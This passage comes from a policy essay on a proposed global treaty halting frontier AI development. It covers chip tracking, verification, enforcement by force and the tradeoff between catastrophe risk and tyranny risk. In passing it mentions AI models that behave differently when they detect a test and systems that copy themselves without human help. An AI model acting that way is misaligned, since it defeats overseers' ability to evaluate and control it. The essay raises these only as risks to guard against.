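Koopmanschap and Barten relied on public research and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Some hiding places are also less practical than they sound. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a country could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Supplying power would be feasible and cooling easy, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. At the same failure rate, training on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and technicians could not reach the chips without raising the capsules. Satellites could also spot the shipyards and cable-laying vessels during construction. Teague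 and colleagues judge that a rich government could do it at great cost, but would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking factory.

### Tracking new chips

New chips should be much easier to track, because the most advanced ones come from a few factories. The treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Members could buy AI chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members.

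This step depends on a small group of governments. Taiwan matters most because its company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Its disputed status complicates signing a treaty led by China, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Netherlands and South Korea would also have to cooperate, because their companies supply essential machines and memory.

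A country that refused to join could keep using its existing chips for several years. It could also try to make its own, though only China is close to doing so on a useful scale.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could prove what they had been used for. *Part III* of a series on such chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report what the main chip had computed or block forbidden work.

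Rival governments would have to trust the device, and each would fear that the other had built in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

Inspectors could also take some finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they tested one chip in every thousand at random, the chance of catching at least one of n altered chips would be

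1 − 0.999^n.

Inspectors testing chips at random would almost certainly discover a batch of 10,000 altered chips. They would have a 63 percent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single altered chip. Random testing therefore defends well against a large secret training run but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised chip.

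None of this would help soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. Countries would then have to replace or modify their existing chips. Until then, inspectors would need to visit the data centres, and chips they could not monitor would have to stay switched off.

### Limits on research

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Otherwise, better methods would eventually let people build a dangerous system with too few chips for inspectors to notice. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

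A worldwide limit would probably be hardest to enforce on small-scale research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models on fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

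Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including resident auditors, software that scans companies' code, interviews with researchers and rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, few enough for governments to watch.

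Most researchers would presumably obey the law, and investors would leave. Scher roughly guesses that effort on this research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years.

But progress might not slow in proportion, since a single idea can be worth years of ordinary work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold. AI systems may also take over most of the research, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people. A country outside the treaty could host researchers who wanted to continue.

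### Inspections and force

If a member suspected another of hiding something, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected member would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country has no right to refuse such an inspection, although no country has ever requested one.

This version of the inspections is weaker because the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. China and the United States could each block inspections of sites in their own country. A veto would look suspicious, and the two countries would continue to spy on each other, but inspections in the two countries with the most AI computing power would still depend on their consent.

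Members would normally begin with diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions against a country that cheated or stayed outside the treaty. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Any country could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and would remain a possible target.

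In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept the use of force to enforce a ban, including war if a country that broke it chose to escalate. They want governments to make the threat very clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates and the threat never has to be carried out.

Governments are willing to use force to stop some weapons programmes, and the precedents are mostly nuclear. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, and a bombing campaign followed in 1998 when Iraq stopped complying.

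However, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also built nuclear weapons. People generally consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low, but four failures would be far too many for a limit on AI if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

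### When a major power refuses

The treaty could probably restrain most small countries whether or not they agreed, because they have few chips, make no advanced ones, and would find it hard to defy the United States and China together. It could do far less to restrain those two countries.

If the United States refused, the coalition would face the country with most of the world's AI computing power. Cutting off new chips would not take away the ones it already has. China has far less computing power, so a coalition could slow it down. But the United States has been trying to slow China down for four years, and Chinese developers are only months behind.

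That leaves force, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A threat is credible only if the other side believes that carrying it out would still make sense when the time came. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance d that a rival's AI project will kill everyone. Bombing the project would remove a share s of that risk but create a chance w of nuclear war, which would be a fraction k as bad as human extinction. If these are the only considerations, an attack makes sense when

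d × s > w × k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing an AI project would halve the chance that it causes extinction, that the bombing has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be half as bad as extinction. The government should then attack only if it thinks the project has a more than 20 percent chance of causing extinction.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade governments to join the treaty. A government that believed this figure could sensibly sign and still decide not to bomb a nuclear power. Its rival might guess this and ignore the threat of attack. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. A threat from a government that agreed with them would be credible, but only if the rival was convinced that the government really believed this.

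*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related danger that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. Patell and Guest think an adversary that feared for its survival might accept the risk of nuclear war, though the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. If Patell and Guest are right, some threats over AI would be credible, but even those would be dangerous.

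Patell and Guest would rather reduce the fear by having the United States promise not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to believe, because overwhelming power might be worth more than any penalty for breaking it and a later president might have different aims. A country asked to halt its AI work would have similar doubts about whether the others were halting theirs.

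Some critics think these problems make any treaty a mistake. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that countries cheat when they feel threatened. They also doubt that anyone would give foreign inspectors enough access to models and code. In their view, the United States would lose its lead by limiting itself.

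Their prediction is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaty, and inspectors carried out hundreds in the treaty's first few years. McBride and Thierer accept that governments could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive and hard to move. Advanced AI chips are also scarce and expensive, although they expect the resources needed to train AI to become more widely available. So the disagreement is partly about how long the necessary chips will remain easy to track.

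### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make a treaty much harder or impossible to enforce. Barnett also helped draft the treaty.

He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued progress in training algorithms and new kinds of AI that need far less computing. In the other three, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases a system that can survive and copy itself without human help. He rates six more as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and better ways to train one model across many small sites. He considers the remaining four reversible, including governments' refusal to accept inspections and their unwillingness to punish violations.

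Governments that refuse inspectors today could therefore find that inspections no longer work if they change their minds later. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability every year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to repeat, in the same time, a training run that takes 10,000 today.

| Reduction each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
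|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 41 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| 60 times | 167 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Even at the slowest rate, the necessary cluster would shrink within two years from one that satellites can usually find to one that looks like any other commercial building. At the fastest rate, it would fall below the treaty's limit of 16 chips. A ban on research is meant to prevent this, so the treaty could fail if governments enforced the chip limits but not the ban.

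Once someone has built a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop other systems that could cause a catastrophe directly. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If any of these models meets his definition, limits on training are no longer enough.

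Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to act. This is a good argument for modest preparations, such as recording where chips are, because governments can abandon them if the danger turns out to be small. It is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, because uncertainty about timing does not show that the benefits of a halt would outweigh its harms.

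### Whether partial controls prepare the way

Barnett treats export controls as preparation for a wider limit. Officials who enforce them learn to trace chips and catch smugglers. Controls on chipmaking machines keep production in a few countries, where inspectors could later monitor it. He also recommends that new chips report their location and that small buyers rent computing from large data centres instead of owning chips. These measures would all make a later treaty easier to enforce.

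Chip controls can also make a treaty harder to enforce. They gave Chinese buyers a reason to use smugglers, who leave few records, and treaty inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips. If the controls spur China to make enough chips of its own, production will be less concentrated and the offer of chips will be a weaker incentive to join the treaty.

Chip controls may also deepen distrust. The treaty needs China's consent, and for years American officials have described the controls as a way to keep China behind. Chinese leaders could easily see a request to inspect their data centres as another attempt to do so.

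Scher and colleagues would repurpose the restriction on chips, denying them to any country outside the treaty and supplying those that joined. China could then obtain chips by accepting the same limits as the United States. The restriction, now a source of distrust, might become a reason to join if China believed the United States would honor the treaty.

The United States has already shown that it will trade technology restrictions for other things. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration shelved several restrictions on Chinese technology in early 2026, including one that would have limited sales of Chinese equipment to American data centres, to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. The decision suggests that the United States could offer to lift restrictions in return for an AI agreement, but may also give them up for something unrelated before negotiations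 begin.

Scher and colleagues do not expect countries to adopt the whole treaty at once. They describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and then to binding limits. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent for starting with what inspectors can check. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty limited their size. But a modest first agreement could satisfy politicians and make them less willing to negotiate a second.

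### Official proposals in late 2026

No government has proposed anything close to the draft treaty. By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three plans, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

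Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would do little about a dangerous model the company kept for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any such American law would do little to restrain a Chinese laboratory that developed and used its models in China.

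On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. These subjects do not include a limit on training. The compact could include the two most important countries, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20, but many smaller countries do not.

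A week earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His proposal would cover the most countries, but he cannot compel any country to take part. The United States and China can also veto Security Council sanctions, including sanctions against themselves.

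Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

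## What binding everyone would cost

Even if a worldwide limit on AI worked, enforcing it might do more harm than it prevented. The argument for binding everyone therefore includes the premise that the limit would do less harm than the catastrophe it averts. The harm from enforcement depends heavily on what officials would have to watch. Inspecting large data centres would directly affect few people, while policing every powerful computer would affect almost everyone.

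### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made the best-known argument for considering very intrusive enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

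In Bostrom's main example, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and somebody would have used the bomb. Bostrom thinks it is simply luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

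Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

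The remedy depends on the danger. If individuals could easily destroy cities, states would need enough surveillance to catch them before they acted. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, the world would need an authority that could restrain states. If one person could make a virus capable of killing billions, the world would need both, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

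Bostrom expects partial measures to achieve little against a weapon that anyone could make. Halving the number of people willing to use it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, illustrates what fuller protection might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

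Bostrom does not recommend building it. He calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but leaves open whether the reasons against them outweigh it. Among those reasons, he warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people with a harmful ideology who captured a world government might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would, he says, be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever gained control of it.

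He suggests designing such a system so that it works only with the consent of several independent bodies. He also thinks governments might sensibly start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. But a full system would take years to build, so a government that waited for a clear danger might start too late.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

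### Large data centres and ordinary computers

Training the most advanced AI still takes a large data centre, so governments could limit it today without watching everyone. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why this may not last. Officials limiting the most advanced systems of the day can concentrate on the largest sites, because those systems keep needing more computing power. Limiting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, gets harder because the cost of reaching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task needing a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

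She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Officials would watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A worldwide halt would begin with the largest data centres. But governments would have to keep everyone's AI below the same level of ability, even as better methods made that level easier to reach. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to stop methods from improving, but enforcing it would add a different kind of surveillance.

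| | Large training sites | AI research | Every capable computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom officials watch | Data-centre operators and chip buyers | Perhaps tens of thousands of specialists | Almost everyone |
| What they see | Chips, power use and training code | Experiments and unpublished ideas | Private files and activity |
| What people lose | More capable general-purpose AI | Freedom to study some subjects | Most of their privacy |

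The costs would also differ. If 1,000 data centres each had 20 resident inspectors, at $200,000 a year per inspector (invented numbers), the bill would be $4 billion. Bostrom's tags would cost about $1.1 trillion.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. A treaty on large data centres would do the first two, but legislatures could approve it in the normal way. Policing every computer would extend the restrictions from a few companies to the whole population.

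### Power for whoever enforces the limit

In a 2023 online debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a government able to enforce a global pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose opposed such a pause even if governments could achieve it, because lasting tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a government that banned private AI development might exempt its own security agencies. AI work would then move into the military, with less public scrutiny, and leaders might use the results to seize power at home. An international ban without exemptions could avoid this, but Bostrom thinks the body enforcing it might drift towards global totalitarianism.

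One reply is that a state can hold great power without giving any one person control of it. A LessWrong discussion, *How powerful AIs get cheap*, gives the example of nuclear weapons. No one could use them to blackmail their own country without the cooperation of many people in the chain of command, yet the state is still strong enough to enforce nuclear non-proliferation.

Another reply is that continuing to build AI could also concentrate power. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai lists this among the problems that people may be unable to solve without a pause lasting decades. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that there are reasons to worry about giving any group the means to steer AI development, but thinks these concerns call for designing those means carefully.

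Fear of tyranny is a much stronger objection to policing every computer than to limiting large data centres. Officials can find a large data centre using satellite pictures and chip sales records, which reveal little about what a dissident is doing. But limiting data centres could still lead to tyranny if a government stopped everyone else's projects and kept its own, since it could gain enormous power without watching anyone.

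### Lost cures and slower growth

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

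(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent, but that threshold depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Many supporters of a halt want to build superintelligence later, so a comparison with never building it is of limited use. Bostrom's model also covers waiting, and assumes that people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year of the wait. If waiting lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 20 to 5 percent, then under the model people alive today would gain from any wait shorter than about seven years. Fewer than 1 percent of people actually die each year, so the true limit would be longer. Bostrom's more detailed versions mostly favour short waits, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but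 useful progress.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead* (2026) calls this kind of case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom answered that he had considered only the interests of people alive today and did not endorse this as his overall view. Counting future generations makes a great difference, since he had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays reduced the risk of extinction.

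A limit on general-purpose AI would also allow other medical research to continue. Bostrom accepts that progress there would make waiting less harmful. If medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry a lower risk of death than a 10-year wait does now.

Halting AI could also cause a recession. Bostrom worries that people would then see the world as a fight over limited resources, which could increase conflict.

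### Safety research and the catch-up afterwards

Belrose also argued that a pause would hamper safety research. Researchers learn to control AI by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes, but a pause would leave them with only existing systems. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose AI to study, and Belrose thinks most of the theories they produced in that period were useless or misleading.

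When Belrose wrote this, the most advanced models were about as capable as GPT-4. If a pause began now, researchers would have much more capable models to study, including some that behave differently when they detect a test. This weakens the objection, although a long pause would still prevent researchers from testing their methods on anything more powerful.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest when developers have a nearly launch-ready system that they can test directly. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause briefly. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop development at a precise moment, so the danger would keep growing while governments arranged the pause. It also suggests that one pause would make another more likely.

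Opponents of an early pause predict a backlash instead. In the discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a sceptic imagines campaigners trying to stop several models in turn. Companies release the models anyway, nothing terrible happens, and nobody listens when a dangerous model arrives. Both predictions are about public opinion, and neither has been tested, because no government has yet paused AI development.

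A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI ability. If the computing power available for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments lifted the limit all at once, developers could use all of that computing power immediately, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes.

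Governments could avoid some of the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, a 16-fold increase would take two years. Belrose doubted that governments would lift the limit in such an orderly way.

Belrose also assumed that a pause would not affect chip development, but the draft treaty would restrict chip production and research on cheaper training. Even a pause without those restrictions would reduce demand for chips. In *yams's Shortform*, the pseudonymous yams notes that data-centre construction has prompted companies to build and restart nuclear power plants, and argues that nobody can judge the size of the jump without calculating it for a concrete proposal.

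### A halt that never ends

Governments might promise a temporary halt and never lift it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the halt was due to end, officials could decide to wait a little longer. They and their successors would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would personally lose little by waiting. A worldwide ban would also remove the competition that normally prevents such delays.

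An expiry date would help keep the halt from lasting too long, because its supporters would have to win agreement to renew it. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin expects the lost benefits of AI to make long restraint politically difficult. If he is right, the halt ending too early may be a greater danger than it lasting too long.

A halt would also need very strong enforcement to become permanent. A limit that covered only large sites would gradually stop working as training became cheaper, unless governments also suppressed research or extended the limit to small computers. People could still decide to end a halt, whereas extinction would be irreversible, but their decision would come too late for those who had died waiting.

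### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should mainly invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than either impose a universal limit or do nothing. Limits on who can obtain powerful AI, they argue, would need ever harsher enforcement as costs fell. Such limits would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so a single leak or a flaw in one widely used model could do great damage.

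Their best example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they are now used mainly for defense because defenders also used them and had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, the two researchers recommend measures such as screening DNA orders, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

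Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies quickly. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they think it gains little time because open-weight models are only months behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience at the core of American AI strategy.

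Resilience has limits against both misuse and loss of control. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) warns that scientific progress could let someone create a far deadlier disease than anyone can make today. Toner prefers resilience to long-term restrictions on access, but she is pessimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

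Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this tension. They write that if AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, restricting access might be necessary, and some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, would be dangerous. They recommend these measures because they think that outcome is unlikely. Their case for resilience is therefore strongest when the threat is misuse, and it offers little reassurance to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

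### How much added risk of tyranny would be too much

Suppose that a partial control leaves a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a universal control leaves 5 percent. Suppose also that lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and that the two controls do not differ in any other way. As before, p and u are the risks of catastrophe under the partial and the universal control. Let k be how bad tyranny is as a share of the catastrophe, and T the amount the universal control adds to the chance of tyranny. The universal control is worse than the partial one when

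T > (p − u) / k.

With these numbers, (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.30, so the universal control is worse if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk with partial control | Risk with universal control | Tyranny compared with catastrophe | Highest acceptable increase in the chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
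| Original example | 20% | 5% | Half as bad | 30 points |
| Tyranny is worse | 20% | 5% | Equally bad | 15 points |
| Universal control leaks | 20% | 15% | Half as bad | 10 points |
| Resilience halves both risks | 10% | 2.5% | Half as bad | 15 points |
| AI is less dangerous | 5% | 1% | Half as bad | 8 points |
| AI is almost certain to be fatal | 95% | 20% | Half as bad | Any increase |

People who accept this reasoning can still reach opposite conclusions. A commenter on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* puts the risk from misaligned AI at about 5 percent and fears that heavy regulation would barely reduce it while making permanent totalitarianism more likely. *AI pause can be the best course of action* starts from the same 5 percent estimate and concludes that a pause could still be right. Both positions can be consistent, because they may rest on different estimates of how well a pause would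 work and how much it would threaten freedom.

Counting the harm from delay lowers the acceptable increase. At today's rate, almost 4 percent of the world's population would die in five years. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the catastrophe is human extinction, and only people alive now count, the limit in the original example falls from 30 to about 22 points.

Partial control also carries a risk of tyranny, so universal control adds only the difference between the two risks. If the AI developers that partial control leaves free to continue had a 15 percent chance of producing a lasting tyranny, and universal control had a 25 percent chance, universal control would add only 10 percentage points.

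Narayanan and Kapoor object to this method. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that anyone can measure how wrong it is to restrict people's freedom for reasons those people could reasonably reject. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions prove false.

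This is a good reason not to treat 30 points as a measurement. The calculation can still help two people find out what they disagree about, which is often the kind of control they have in mind. Inspecting large data centres for five years seems unlikely to add 30 points to the chance of lasting tyranny, but recording everyone's activity for generations might. Someone who expects researchers to make AI safe within five years can therefore count mainly the risk from inspecting large sites, while someone who expects the work to take 50 years must add the risk from suppressing research or policing small computers.
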